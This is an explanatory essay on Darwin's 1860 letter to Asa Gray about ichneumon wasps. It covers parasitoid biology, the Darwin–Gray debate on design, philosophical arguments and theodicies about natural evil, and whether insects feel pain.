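# Darwin's ichneumon wasp letter and the problem of suffering in nature

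## What Darwin wrote to Asa Gray

On 22 May 1860 the English naturalist Charles Darwin wrote to Asa Gray, professor of botany at Harvard, that he could not believe a good and all-powerful God had deliberately made wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. These wasps are the Ichneumonidae, a very large family whose larvae feed on or inside insects, spiders and other arthropods, often caterpillars. The remark is one sentence in a long private letter, much of it about book sales and reviews, but it has become a standard example in arguments about God and suffering. Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good, now cite such cases when they argue that wild animals suffer on a vast scale. Some writers on artificial intelligence use the wasp to argue that power and intelligence do not bring goodness.

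*On the Origin of Species* had come out six months before the letter, in November 1859, and Gray was its strongest scientific supporter in the United States. Darwin had told him about the theory in July 1857, when very few people knew of it, as Miles recounts in *Charles Darwin and Asa Gray Discuss Teleology and Design* (2001). Gray had since negotiated Darwin's share of the profits from the American edition and reviewed the book favourably. He was also an orthodox Presbyterian. Both men had studied natural theology, the attempt to learn from nature that God exists and what God is like. Its best-known author, William Paley, argued that the fit between an animal's organs and its needs shows a designer, and that this designer wants creatures to be happy. According to Miles, the religious critics of the *Origin* worried less about Genesis than about what would become of purpose if new species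 arose from random variation.

### The passage of 22 May

The Darwin Correspondence Project, which publishes the letter as *To Asa Gray 22 May [1860]*, has not found the letter of 7 May from Gray that Darwin was answering. Darwin's phrase "Certainly I agree with you", near the end, suggests that Gray had assured him his theory need not lead to atheism, but anything else Gray may have asked is guesswork.

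Darwin began by admitting that the subject was "always painful" to him and that he was "bewildered". He had not meant to write atheistically, but he could not see, as plainly as others did and as he would have liked to, "evidence of design & beneficence on all sides of us". There seemed to him "too much misery in the world", though he later judged that happiness on the whole prevails. Paley had treated design and beneficence as a pair, but misery counts first against beneficence, since a cruel or indifferent designer could have made a world that contains it.

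Darwin then gave particular examples, writing that he could not persuade himself that a "beneficent & omnipotent" God had "designedly created" these wasps with the "express intention" that they should feed inside living caterpillars, or that such a God had meant cats to play with mice. "Designedly" and "express intention" both concern what God set out to do. Darwin was denying that a good God had aimed at this way of feeding, which leaves open that God made a world where it came about. By writing "I cannot persuade myself", he also said only that he could not believe it, and did not claim to have disproved it. Readers usually forget the cat, which adds an example of suffering that may serve no need, since a larva has to eat but a cat does not obviously have to play with a mouse.

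Darwin then moved from the wasp and the cat to the eye. Since he did not believe that God had expressly designed the wasp's habit, he saw "no necessity in the belief" that God had expressly designed the eye. This was a large step, because the eye was the natural theologians' favourite example of design. Later that year, Gray named the eye and the hand as the cases that come closest to demonstrating design.

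But Darwin could not be content to look at "this wonderful universe & especially the nature of man" and attribute everything to brute force. He was inclined to think that everything resulted from "designed laws", with the details, good or bad, left to "what we may call chance". On this view, God may have designed the general laws of nature but not their particular results. Darwin at once added that this did not satisfy him, that the whole subject was too deep for the human intellect, and that a dog "might as well speculate on the mind of Newton".

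He returned to the laws in the next paragraph, which helps explain what he meant by chance. He wrote that lightning kills a man, good or bad, through very complex natural laws, and that still more complex laws produce a child who may turn out to be mentally disabled. Other laws might have produced the first human beings, and an all-knowing Creator who "foresaw every future event & consequence" may have expressly designed all these laws. Chance events in this sense still have causes, but the laws behind them operate regardless of whom they help or hurt. Darwin therefore held that his views were "not at all necessarily atheistical", though he admitted that the more he thought, the more bewildered he became.

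Set out as premises and conclusions, the passage runs roughly as follows:

1. If God expressly designed every living thing, then God intended the young of the Ichneumonidae to feed inside living caterpillars.
2. A beneficent and omnipotent God would not have intended that.
3. So a beneficent and omnipotent God did not expressly design every living thing.
4. If some creatures came by their structures and habits without express design, the eye may have arisen without it too.
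5. So nothing compels the belief that God expressly designed the eye.
6. But brute force alone cannot account for the universe, and least of all for human nature.
7. So perhaps God designed the laws of nature and left the details to chance.

The conclusions are modest. Step 3 rules out one account of how God made things, and step 5 removes a reason for belief without asserting the opposite belief. The argument's moral force depends on premise 2, and a theologian will ask whether a good God might have had some reason that Darwin could not see. Naturalists had been defending the wasp in similar ways for decades. Darwin gave no argument for premise 6 and said only that he found the alternative unbelievable.

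Darwin had already noticed a more serious weakness in step 7. In a letter to Gray about three months earlier, which Miles quotes, he wrote that for an omnipotent and omniscient Creator "to foresee is the same as to preordain", and that thinking about this put him into an "uncomfortable puzzle". If so, a Creator who designed the laws and foresaw every consequence also ordained the wasp. Moving God's design from the details to the laws makes the intention less direct, but it hardly removes the responsibility. This may be partly why the notion did not satisfy Darwin.

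Quoting the wasp sentence alone leaves out almost all of this argument. Klopfstein, Santos and colleagues (2019), in *Darwin wasps*, proposed a new popular name for the family in honour of the letter and printed the sentence at the head of their article, without the part about the cat. They wrote that the wasps played a "pivotal role" in convincing Darwin that a benevolent god could not have created everything. That is fair to step 3, but "pivotal" is more than the letter supports, because Darwin offered the wasp as an illustration after his theory was already in print. A reader who has only the sentence will probably take it for a declaration of unbelief. The most serious omission is the step to the eye, which makes plain that Darwin's target was the separate design of each creature. The next most serious is his refusal to conclude that everything results from brute force. Without it, he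 appears to have settled a question that he said he could not settle.

### What the larvae do

Meier, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Species richness estimation of the Afrotropical Darwin wasps (Hymenoptera, Ichneumonidae)*, put the number of described species in the family at 26,200. The true number is certainly much larger. The entomologist Henry Townes estimated 60,000 from the unnamed specimens in his own collection, and later specialists have thought that too low. For Africa south of the Sahara and the neighbouring islands, Meier and colleagues estimate between 9,206 and 15,577 species, compared with 2,322 on record. Klopfstein and colleagues note that, with very few exceptions, the larvae attack spiders or the immature stages of insects that go through a full metamorphosis, and eventually kill the host. This makes them parasitoids, animals whose young develop on or in a single host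 and normally kill it, whereas a parasite usually leaves its host alive.

In the life cycle Darwin had in mind, the female lays her egg inside a caterpillar. The caterpillar's immune system could destroy the egg, so the wasp has to disable it. *The Unconventional Viruses of Ichneumonid Parasitoid Wasps* describes two of the ways wasps do this. Females of some species inject immunosuppressive proteins from the venom gland along with the egg, and others inject virus-like particles, made in the genital tract, that carry active molecules into the host's body. The caterpillar then keeps developing with the larva inside it. According to *Post-Egression Host Tissue Feeding is Another Strategy of Host Regulation*, a parasitoid larva first absorbs nutrients from the host's blood and later often eats its tissues, as a predator would, but it feeds on only one animal in its life. The host usually dies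 only when the larva has finished growing. The larva then pupates and emerges as a free-living adult.

Caterpillars can even survive after the larva leaves. In the Braconidae, the sister family with similar habits, *A species-level taxonomic review and host associations of Glyptapanteles* reports that the hosts of four wasp species were still alive after the larvae came out, though they did not try to bite when pinched. *Is direct bodyguard manipulation a parasitoid-induced stress sleep?* discusses another braconid case, in which the surviving caterpillar of a cabbage butterfly guards the wasp's pupa and reacts aggressively to approaching predators.

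Darwin's phrase about feeding "within the living bodies of caterpillars" does not describe every ichneumonid. Biologists divide parasitoids into koinobionts, whose hosts go on developing after the attack, and idiobionts, which, as *Traits across trophic levels interact to influence parasitoid establishment* explains, paralyse the host so that it stops developing. Many idiobiont larvae feed from the outside of the paralysed host. Darwin's phrase fits the koinobionts that live inside a host, which is often still crawling and eating. Retellings in which a paralysed caterpillar is slowly hollowed out from within confuse the two groups.

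Darwin also wrote as though the whole family fed inside living caterpillars. *Dietary Challenges for Parasitoid Wasps* traces this habit to several separate origins within the family, with most of the species that share it in one large group of subfamilies. Other ichneumonids feed externally on various insects or attack pupae. Some internal feeders also fit his description only loosely. In the subfamily Anomaloninae, the female lays her egg in the caterpillar, but the larva stays in its first stage until the host has pupated, so it does most of its eating in the pupa. Darwin's example still holds, since thousands of species do what he described, but these differences affect what the host might undergo and for how long.

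### Earlier appearances

Darwin had complained of nature's cruelty before, in a much lighter tone. In the letter *To J. D. Hooker 13 July [1856]* he told his friend, the botanist Joseph Hooker, that a "Devil's chaplain" could fill a remarkable book with nature's works, which he called "clumsy, wasteful, blundering low & horridly cruel". Writers often quote this beside the wasp sentence, but it doesn't mention wasps. Its subject is waste, and cruelty comes last in the list of adjectives. Darwin had asked the zoologist Thomas Huxley whether certain jellyfish-like animals might take in sperm through the mouth with the seawater, and Huxley had replied with a joke about the indecency of the process. That reminded Darwin of the pollen that plants waste.

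Darwin also mentioned the larvae in the *Origin*, at the end of the chapter on instinct. On page 244 of the first edition, which the *Online Variorum of Darwin's Origin of Species* reproduces, he listed them with the young cuckoo that throws its foster-brothers out of the nest and the ants that make slaves. He proposed to regard such instincts as "small consequences" of one general law, rather than as "specially endowed or created". Under that law, living things multiply and vary, and the strongest live while the weakest die. In this passage Darwin explained the larvae's behavior by natural selection and made no argument about God's goodness.

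In the letter to Gray, Darwin uses the same larvae and adds a moral premise. He also relies on the *Origin* without saying so. Step 4 of the argument, from the wasp to the eye, would be weak if Darwin had no idea how an intricate organ could arise without design. A believer could then have answered that the wasp is an exception and that the eye was still designed. Darwin was entitled to treat them alike because one process could account for both.

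### Lightning, gnats and pigeons

Gray wrote back on 17 June, in another letter that has not survived, and Darwin replied from a water-cure establishment on 3 July. In *To Asa Gray 3 July [1860]*, he wrote that his mind was in a "simple muddle" about designed laws and undesigned consequences. He then pressed the question with examples. When he shot a bird for food, he did it designedly. If a good man stood under a tree and lightning killed him, did God kill him designedly? Darwin observed that many people think so, but "I can't & don't." He asked whether Gray, if he did think so, also believed that God designed for a particular swallow to snap up a particular gnat at a particular instant.

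Darwin thought the man and the gnat were in the "same predicament". He concluded that if God designed neither death, there is no good reason to think that God must have designed the "first birth or production" of men or gnats. The inference is open to doubt, since someone may intend to make a thing without intending the way it ends. The argument is strongest as a demand for consistency, because a believer who sees purpose in the swallow's beak but none in the gnat's death should explain where the purpose stops. Darwin could not explain this either, and he closed by repeating that he could not attribute human aspiration to "blind, brute force".

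Gray answered Darwin publicly in the last of three anonymous articles for the *Atlantic Monthly*, published in October 1860 and reprinted in *Darwiniana* (1876), a collection of his essays on evolution. Probably with Darwin's letters in mind, he mentioned people who believe in designed laws ("whatever that expression means") but not in designed particulars. He would not call them atheists, and he wrote that he and they could puzzle each other equally with questions. But he judged it "superficial and contradictory" to hold that living forms were designed generally and not particularly. He argued that Darwin's theory concerned how species came about and left the question of why unchanged.

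Gray also advised Darwin to assume, as long as nobody knew the physical cause of variation, that "variation has been led along certain beneficial lines". He compared natural selection to gravity. Streams running down a slope wear their own channels, he argued, but someone may still have assigned their courses. If the streams form useful lines of irrigation that gravity cannot account for, we should believe that their distribution was planned. On this view, natural selection acts on variation that God has already guided.

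Darwin reread the article in November and thought it admirable, but he could not agree with Gray on this point. His reply, in *To Asa Gray 26 November [1860]*, used the fantail pigeon as a counterexample. Breeders had produced its extravagant tail by selecting birds with odd feathers, simply because they liked the look. If God leads variation, Darwin argued, then God led the fantail's feathers to vary "in order to gratify the caprice of a few men". He added that if the fantail had been a wild bird that used its tail to sail before the wind, everyone would have called the tail a beautiful and designed adaptation. Since the same variation can seem designed in a wild bird but not in a domestic one, the appearance of design is poor evidence that God guided the variation.

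This objection would hold even if no animal suffered. Miles reads the whole exchange as a problem of theodicy, or explaining why a good and all-powerful God would permit evil, and sums up Darwin's wish as "Design without suffering". This reading fits the May letter much better than the November one. Darwin had two separate complaints, one about the character of a God who designs everything and the other about whether variation shows any sign of direction. The second has held up better scientifically. Gray's advice depended on the cause of variation being unknown, and geneticists have since found that mutations arise regardless of whether they will be useful.

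Darwin and Gray kept writing to each other without settling the question. When Gray asked in 1861 what would convince him of design, Darwin answered that he would believe in it if he saw an angel and other people who saw it too assured him that he was not mad. He had also asked the geologist Charles Lyell whether God had designed the shape of Darwin's nose. In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), he rejected Gray's idea of a guided stream of variation. He argued that if God had preordained every useful variation, then the looseness of inheritance, which produces many injuries, and the overproduction of young, which produces the struggle for existence, would be "superfluous laws of nature". But he also reasoned that an omniscient Creator foresees everything and therefore ordains it. This was the same puzzle as in February 1860, and he now called it as insoluble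 as that of free will and predestination.

Miles suggests that Darwin, like Paley, started from nature and asked whether it pointed to God, whereas Gray already believed in God and expected to find design. This explains well why the same facts troubled Darwin more than Gray. Miles also suggests that Gray placed design in the overall plan and did not require it in the details, but this is harder to reconcile with the 1860 article, in which Gray attacked almost exactly that position.

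### Gray on waste and distress

In the *Atlantic* article, Gray addressed what he considered the strongest point against his own view, that natural selection keeps a few improvements out of a vast number of variations that are useless and "born to perish". He answered that nature is full of such cases. Many raindrops fall back into the ocean they came from, but it does not follow that rain was never meant to water the land. A thousand or more seeds, pollen grains, eggs or young come to nothing for each one that succeeds. People knew about waste on this scale long before Darwin wrote, so if it refutes design, it does so without his theory.

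Gray made the same argument about distress, more briefly. One reviewer had objected to the idea that the Creator would place some species in unfavourable circumstances. Gray replied that such critics must live in a world "where imperfection and distress were never heard of". Both are commonly observed, and any theory has to account for them. This is a very good defence of Darwin against his religious critics, because it shows that evolution did not create the difficulty. But it falls short as an answer to Darwin's own complaint, which was that the misery he saw in nature kept him from seeing the beneficence. He had never claimed that his theory put the misery there.

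By 1876 Gray had a stronger argument. In the essay that closes *Darwiniana* he conceded that the older natural theology could no longer account for the facts. He recalled the fabled woman of Ephesus, who carried a calf every day and could still carry it when it had become an ox, and thought believers in design could not do the same with the growing body of facts. He traced the mistake to combining design with the separate creation of each species. That combination could not explain the losers in the struggle for life, which had embarrassed the older natural theologians, whereas Darwin's theory gave them a function. A pine forest sheds clouds of pollen for every grain that reaches a female flower, but wind pollination requires little of the trees and prevents inbreeding, so the excess is part of a sound method. Gray extended this to life as a whole: "Without the competing multitude, no struggle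 for life", and without the struggle no adaptation and no rise from lower forms to higher ones.

This is Gray's best reply to the letter of May 1860, and it could be stretched to cover the wasp, whose larva is one competitor among many in a process that also produced the eye and the human mind. But his examples are raindrops, seeds, spores and pollen, and a grain of pollen that misses its flower does not suffer. Gray can therefore explain why there are so many losers, but not why an omnipotent God should have needed a process in which some of them may be able to feel what is happening to them.

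## Whether the wasp is evidence against a good God

### Defences before Darwin

Naturalists had been reconciling animal suffering with God's goodness for decades before Gray tried it. In the 1830s the geologist William Buckland wrote one of the Bridgewater Treatises, a series that an English earl had endowed in his will to display God's power, wisdom and goodness in creation. Buckland had to explain predators, and the palaeontologist Gould quotes his solution at length in *Nonmoral Nature* (1982). He argued that every animal has to die of something, and a lion kills quickly, so its victim escapes disease, injury and "lingering decay". Lions also keep other animals from outgrowing their food supply, so most of those alive at any time are enjoying themselves. He concluded that predators reduce the total amount of pain.

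Buckland's defense of predators is stronger than it sounds, because it compares death by predator with the deaths that would otherwise occur. But it depends on the predator killing quickly. An ichneumonid larva can feed for days or weeks inside a living caterpillar, which is close to the lingering death that Buckland credited the lion with preventing. Gould complains that Buckland sidestepped the main problem.

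In the first edition of *Principles of Geology* (1830–1833), the geologist Charles Lyell wrote that caterpillars would destroy human agriculture "did not Providence put causes in operation" to restrain them. Lyell was right about the ecology, and growers now release parasitoid wasps to protect their crops. But his argument justifies only some check on caterpillars, not one that eats them from the inside. A Creator who could decide how many eggs a moth lays would also have no need to kill the surplus.

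William Kirby, a country rector and Britain's leading entomologist, focused on the wasp rather than the caterpillar. In the *Introduction to Entomology*, which he wrote with William Spence, he praised the female for braving every danger to feed young that she would usually not live to see, and he thought one could "scarcely deny to them love". He also admired the larva, which gnaws at the caterpillar every day, perhaps for months, but avoids the vital organs. He called this an "instinctive forbearance almost miraculous". He expected readers to marvel in the same way at an imaginary animal that ate a dog from within while sparing its heart and lungs, though most people would think first of the dog. If the caterpillar feels anything, the larva's forbearance prolongs it. Gould compares the process to drawing and quartering, in which the executioner kept the condemned man alive to prolong the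 torment, though he admits that the comparison is inappropriate.

Gould concluded from such passages that these wasps were the "paramount challenge" to God's benevolence in the heyday of natural theology. The historian Sheila Wille disputed this in the *British Journal for the History of Science* in 2015. She found that eighteenth-century naturalists admired the ichneumon as a check on pests, and argued that Gould had attributed a later worry to them.

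Gould's own quotations fit Wille's account rather well. Lyell counted the checks on caterpillars as a benefit and Kirby admired the wasp, while Buckland, whose subject was animal suffering, did not mention it. Buckland's silence may reflect embarrassment, but it is weak evidence. Kirby did feel that the operation needed some excuse, since he granted that it was "strange and apparently cruel". The two historians also partly discuss different periods, since Gould quotes nineteenth-century books. The wasp probably became more of an embarrassment over time, and Darwin's letter has probably made the earlier naturalists look more troubled than they were.

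### How much the suffering counts

Buckland, Lyell and Kirby already believed in a good God and looked for a way to fit the facts to that belief. Philosophers now more often ask how far natural evil, meaning suffering or harm that no human choice caused, should change it. Someone who makes an evidential argument from evil claims that such suffering makes God's existence less probable, without claiming that the two are logically incompatible.

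Paul Draper gave the argument a precise form in *Pain and Pleasure* (1989). He compared theism with what he called the hypothesis of indifference. On that hypothesis, no nonhuman person acting from kindness or malice is responsible for the nature or condition of sentient beings on earth, that is, of beings whose experiences feel good or bad to them. A creator who did not care about suffering would fit it, and so would the absence of any creator. Draper then asked which hypothesis better predicts what people actually observe about pain and pleasure. If E stands for those observations, the comparison runs:

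P(indifference | E) / P(theism | E) = [P(indifference) / P(theism)] × [P(E | indifference) / P(E | theism)]

The left side is the odds after taking the observations into account. The first fraction on the right is the odds before, and the second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better indifference predicts E than theism does.

Draper argued that this ratio is well above one. Pain and pleasure mostly serve survival and reproduction, as claws and lungs do, and some pain has no known purpose. Under indifference, we would expect roughly this, because pain is just another part of the organism. But a good God would have moral reasons to care about pain that don't apply to claws, so theism gives less reason to expect pain to follow the same biological pattern as the rest of the body.

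Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely and ignores all others. If E is five times likelier under indifference than under theism, the odds become five to one against theism, and its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/6. But a person who began at ten to one in favour of theism would still be at two to one in favour. The observations change both people's odds by the same factor, and their conclusions differ because they started with different beliefs.

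Darwin's letter to Gray contains half of this reasoning. He judged that the wasp was not what one would expect from a good and all-powerful God, which amounts to calling P(E | theism) low. He did not ask how likely the wasp would be on a rival view, and he concluded only that God had not expressly designed it. He came much closer in the autobiography he began in 1876, where he asked what advantage there could be in the sufferings of millions of lower animals and remarked that so much suffering "agrees well with" natural selection. Draper later titled a chapter on the subject *Darwin's Argument from Evil*. Natural selection is not a rival to theism, however, and Gray believed in both. Draper's hypothesis of indifference excludes a good God who is responsible for the condition of animals, so evidence for it is evidence against theism, while evidence for natural selection need not be.

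William Rowe's better-known argument starts from a single animal. Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, recalls the example from his 1979 paper, in which lightning starts a fire and a horribly burned fawn suffers for five days before it dies. Rowe reasoned that a good and all-powerful being would prevent such suffering unless doing so meant losing some greater good or allowing something equally bad. He argued that nobody can find such a good in the fawn's case and that it is hard to believe every similar case has one, so there is probably no such being. A caterpillar could take the fawn's place in the argument, though many people doubt that caterpillars feel pain and few doubt that fawns do. The wasp adds regularity, because its young have to feed on a host in every generation, whereas the fire was an accident.

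Draper's comparison also provides a test for any theodicy. If theists would expect the wasp given some further claim, such as a rebellion of angels, then that claim raises P(E | theism), but only in proportion to how probable the claim is if God exists. Even a claim that would explain the wasp perfectly therefore helps theism little unless there is some independent reason to believe it. In another example with invented numbers, E has a probability of 0.5 under indifference, 0.1 under theism without the further claim and 0.5 under theism with it. If the claim has a one in ten chance of being true given theism, P(E | theism) rises to 0.14. The likelihood ratio then drops from 5 to about 3.6, and the probability of theism rises from 17 per cent to about 22 per cent.

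### Free will, human and angelic

In the most familiar theodicy, God wanted creatures who could freely choose the good, and such creatures can also choose to do harm. That may explain murder, but no human chose how the wasp feeds. Christians traditionally extended the explanation to the rest of nature by holding that the first humans' disobedience corrupted it. The dates rule this out, at least in its simple form, because almost all the suffering in the history of life happened before humans existed. The philosopher Kahane writes in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that sentience probably began hundreds of millions of years ago. Fish, which biologists increasingly regard as sentient, appeared about 480 million years ago, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years.

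The theologian William Dembski has tried to defend the traditional view by proposing that God foresaw the human fall and arranged nature to match it in advance. This would explain how the fall could be responsible for suffering that came before it, but it raises a problem of justice, since animals would have suffered for hundreds of millions of years because of what another species was going to do.

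Free agents older than humans might explain animal suffering. C. S. Lewis suggested in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) that a fallen angel had corrupted the animal world before humans appeared. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, used a similar idea to show that God and natural evil could both exist. The story only has to be possible to show this, and it succeeds. To answer Draper's argument, it has to be fairly probable, and people who do not already believe in fallen angels have little reason to think it is.

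The wasp makes the fallen-angel story harder to believe. Gould observes that one vicious species might pass for a leak from Satan's realm, but hundreds of thousands of species live in roughly this way. A theist who blames fallen angels for the wasp also needs a principle for crediting God with the eye. Natural selection accounts for both, and the wasp's ovipositor appears as intricately designed as many of the structures Paley admired. Even if fallen angels were responsible for the wasp, we would still want to know why God gave them power over caterpillars, since people don't normally think that respecting someone's freedom requires giving him a victim.

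### Regular laws and the only way

Darwin's suggestion of designed laws leads to a more promising reply, which Michael Murray develops in *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* (2008). People can learn, plan and act responsibly only in a world where events follow stable patterns. If God stepped in whenever an animal was about to suffer, fire would burn wood but not fawns, and nobody could rely on how things behave. Regularity benefits every creature that has to navigate its surroundings, and it may not be possible without some suffering.

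This is a good reason for God not to rescue each caterpillar. It does less to explain why the laws and starting conditions produced wasps of this kind. Darwin's own difficulty, that for an all-knowing Creator foreseeing an outcome means preordaining it, applies here too. Regularity also does not seem to require the caterpillar to feel anything once the egg is inside it. Gould describes caterpillars that drop from their leaves on a silk thread when a wasp attacks, and a wasp that runs down the thread after them. Pain or alarm might help at that point, but after the egg is laid the main defence is to smother it in blood cells, which a body can do without feeling anything. A world in which pain reliably faded when it could no longer help would be just as regular as this one.

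The theologian Christopher Southgate offers a stronger reply in *The Groaning of Creation* (2008). He argues that an evolving world, with its competition and death, may have been the only way for God to produce creatures as beautiful, diverse and complex as those on earth. The same process produced both the caterpillar's camouflage and the wasp that finds the caterpillar despite it. On this view, God accepted the risk of the wasp because the rest of life could not have been created without that risk, and did not want the wasp for its own sake. Gray had said something similar about struggle in 1876, but Southgate takes the suffering of individual animals far more seriously.

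Evolution may be the only natural process that produces complex animals, but an omnipotent God is the author of natural processes and could presumably have chosen others, or none. Kahane argues that, for someone who believes only in nature, past animal suffering might count as a necessary evil, because no realistic alternative would have led to anything as good. But he denies that this helps the theist, since to a perfect being "all possibilities are realistic". He also notes that there is no selection pressure to ease the suffering of dying animals, because it no longer affects how many young they leave. It is hard to see why God would be bound by that limit.

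Heaven presents a further difficulty because, if God can make a place where creatures flourish without killing one another, it is unclear why he did not start there. Southgate answers that heaven may be able to preserve and perfect creatures that only an evolving world could first have produced. His answer is coherent, but it makes a large claim about what an omnipotent God cannot do, and the main evidence for that claim is that God, if he exists, did use evolution.

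The theologian Gill, who reviewed a new book by Southgate and five others in the *Church Times* in April 2026, also has doubts about the only-way argument. He would follow the closing chapters of Job and challenge sceptics to show how creation could plausibly have been otherwise, rather than deploy the argument "dogmatically". This is more modest, and it shifts the burden of proof to the sceptics. It may shift too much of it to Draper, who only has to judge whether this world is more surprising if a good God made it and does not have to design a better one.

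### Compensation after death

Southgate himself does not think the only-way argument is enough. Even if evolution as a whole is worth the suffering it involves, particular animals suffer and gain nothing from it. His best-known example is the second chick that pelicans hatch as insurance, which usually dies after its sibling drives it from the nest. Southgate holds that God suffers with such a creature, and he hopes it will have a fuller life after death, in what the theologian Jay McDaniel calls "pelican heaven".

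Compensation after death is the only one of these replies that offers the victim anything. A caterpillar eaten by a wasp in its second week might still get to live as a moth, though it is less clear that the moth would be the same individual. A pelican may have enough memory and character to be recognisably the same bird in heaven, but a caterpillar may have no self to restore. Compensation also does not justify the harm. If a surgeon needlessly injures a patient and then pays generous damages, the patient may end up better off, but the surgeon still had no good reason to cause the injury. Compensation can therefore support the only-way argument by making it fairer to individuals, but it cannot replace that argument.

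### The limits of human insight

Someone who finds all these explanations inadequate can still say that God's reasons are beyond us. Darwin half accepted this in his remark to Gray about the dog and Newton. In 1984 the philosopher Stephen Wykstra argued more precisely that failing to see a reason is evidence that there is none only if we would probably have seen it had it existed. A hiker who glances across a meadow and sees no ticks has almost no evidence that the meadow is free of them. If God knows incomparably more than humans do, his reasons for allowing the wasp might well be as hard to see.

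The reply that God may have reasons unknown to us is a serious one against Rowe, because he draws a conclusion about the goods that exist from the goods that people can think of. It is less effective against Draper. Unknown reasons might just as well lead God to prevent the caterpillar's death as to permit it. Without some ground for expecting one kind of reason more than the other, the estimate of how likely such a death would be if God existed stays roughly the same.

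The reply also weakens the believer's own arguments. If humans cannot tell what a good God would do about a caterpillar, they can hardly tell that he would have wanted the eye, or the checks that protect their crops. Believers would also have to give up Paley's argument from the happiness of creatures. Darwin was more consistent than many who have quoted him on either side, because he did not use human ignorance to excuse the wasp and then ignore it when he turned to design.

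### A problem for atheists too

The philosopher Yujin Nagasawa, a theist, thinks the wasp should trouble atheists as well. In *The Problem of Evil for Atheists* (2024), he shifts the focus from particular horrors to natural selection itself, which routinely produces them. He calls this the problem of systemic evil. Many atheists are at least modest optimists, who expect the world to be, overall and fundamentally, not bad. Some, like Richard Dawkins, have said that people should be thankful for the evolutionary process that produced them. Nagasawa argues that if this process guarantees suffering for countless animals, the world does not match what these atheists expect.

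Nagasawa adds that theists are better placed to respond because they can appeal to God and an afterlife, and can also adopt any good answer that an atheist finds in nature, so they "win or draw". Loke (2025), in *Yujin Nagasawa, The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, welcomes the book but notes that the Christian philosophers J. P. Moreland and William Lane Craig had already raised a problem of evil for atheists in 2003.

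The atheist philosopher Graham Oppy replied that he expects the world to be only "not too bad", and that it is. In *Response to Graham Oppy's Review of The Problem of Evil for Atheists*, Nagasawa quotes Darwin's complaint about misery and the examples of the wasp and the cat to suggest that the world looks worse than that. Nagasawa adds that if Oppy is right, theists have no problem either. This last step is weak because theists believe that a perfectly good being with unlimited power made the world. They therefore have reason to expect far more than "not too bad", and a mediocre world would disappoint them much more than it would Oppy.

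*Optimism without theism?* (Kahane 2021) gives the most direct answer, though it responds to an earlier version of the argument, in which Nagasawa called the problem a reason to give up atheism. Kahane points out that atheism implies nothing about how good the world is, so an atheist who finds that evolution and optimism conflict should drop the optimism. Becoming a theist instead would be wishful thinking, like failing an exam and concluding that the teacher must be conspiring against you. Draper's comparison supports this, since the wasp is unsurprising under the hypothesis of indifference, however much an atheist may have hoped for something better. In his reply to Oppy, Nagasawa says that he is not defending the overall plausibility of theism, and Kahane's objection is much weaker against that more limited position.

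It is still doubtful that theists can at least draw with atheists on this problem. An atheist can regret the caterpillar's death and add that nobody arranged it, which is the one natural answer a theist cannot give. But Kahane grants Nagasawa the important point that people who are outraged that a good God would allow so much suffering should not forget the suffering once they decide there is no God. He thinks they can still be grateful, since someone can be glad to be alive in a world that is bad on the whole. He also thinks nobody knows whether the world is bad on the whole, because that depends on how much pleasure there has been alongside the pain, and on a future nobody can foresee.

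## Whether the caterpillar suffers, and whether misery outweighs happiness

The caterpillar may feel neither pleasure nor pain, so that question comes before any attempt to add up the two in nature. Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by specialised nerve cells, usually followed by a defensive reaction. Pain is the unpleasant experience that may come with it. General anaesthesia separates nociception from pain in humans, since a surgeon's cut still sets off nerve signals but the patient feels nothing. Caterpillars certainly have nociception, but it is much harder to establish whether they feel pain. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, a study of ants, treats all the available tests as indirect evidence that can make pain more likely but never prove it.

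### Denying the pain

If animals feel little or nothing, the wasp poses little problem for belief in a good God. St. George Mivart, a devout Catholic and one of Darwin's most effective critics, argued in 1871 that suffering depends on the sufferer's mental condition. In a passage that Gould quotes, Mivart wrote that memory and anticipation account for much of the bitterness of suffering, and that only humans have them in the form this requires. As evidence, he said he had been assured that "lower races of men" feel pain less keenly than cultivated people. Gould points out that this was a favourite racist argument of the period, which Mivart extended to animals.

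Without that evidence, Mivart has only the point about memory and anticipation. It has some force, since dread can make an operation worse than the wound alone. But an animal that cannot look ahead also cannot expect relief. Gould takes Mivart to mean that animals feel little or no pain. This slightly overstates Mivart's view, since he called their pain "real enough" and denied only that it compares with human suffering. So even if Mivart's argument is right, it would only reduce the problem.

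In his 2008 book, Michael Murray examined more careful versions of the claim that animals do not suffer. One holds that a creature consciously feels pain only if it can represent itself as being in pain, which most animals perhaps cannot do. Another holds that animals feel pain but do not mind it, rather like patients who said after a lobotomy that they still had pain but it no longer bothered them. Murray argued only that nobody has shown these ideas to be false, and he warned against treating animals as though they could not suffer. The philosopher Mylan Engel replied that the behaviour, anatomy and physiology of many animals are strong evidence that they feel pain.

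By Draper's test, denying that animals feel pain helps theism only to the extent that the denial is probable. The denial is very improbable for mammals, and a theist who denies only that insects feel pain still has to explain the suffering of Rowe's fawn.

### Insects that keep eating

In 1984 the entomologist Craig Eisemann and several colleagues published what became the standard scientific case against insect pain. They described insects that put their full weight on a crushed foot, and a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it. Reducing Suffering's *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?* quotes another of their examples, insects that "go about their normal life whilst being eaten by large internal parasitoids". This is the same as Darwin's example. A caterpillar that behaves normally while a larva eats it does not seem to be in agony.

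Insects' failure to react to injury is weak evidence that they feel no pain. Gibbons and Sarlak (2020), in *Inhibition of pain or response to injury in invertebrates and vertebrates*, note that hunger and feeding also suppress reactions to injury in chickens, cats and rats, which nobody takes as proof that those animals feel no pain. Meghan Barrett and Bob Fischer later answered the 1984 paper point by point. According to Abraham Rowe's *Research Summary* of their article, they object that the stories of unconcerned insects are anecdotes. When researchers counted, only 0.63 per cent of badly injured black soldier fly larvae tried to eat their own wounds. Other insects do attend to injuries. A bumblebee, for example, will groom the antenna that a hot probe has touched. Barrett and Fischer conclude only that whether insects feel pain is an open question.

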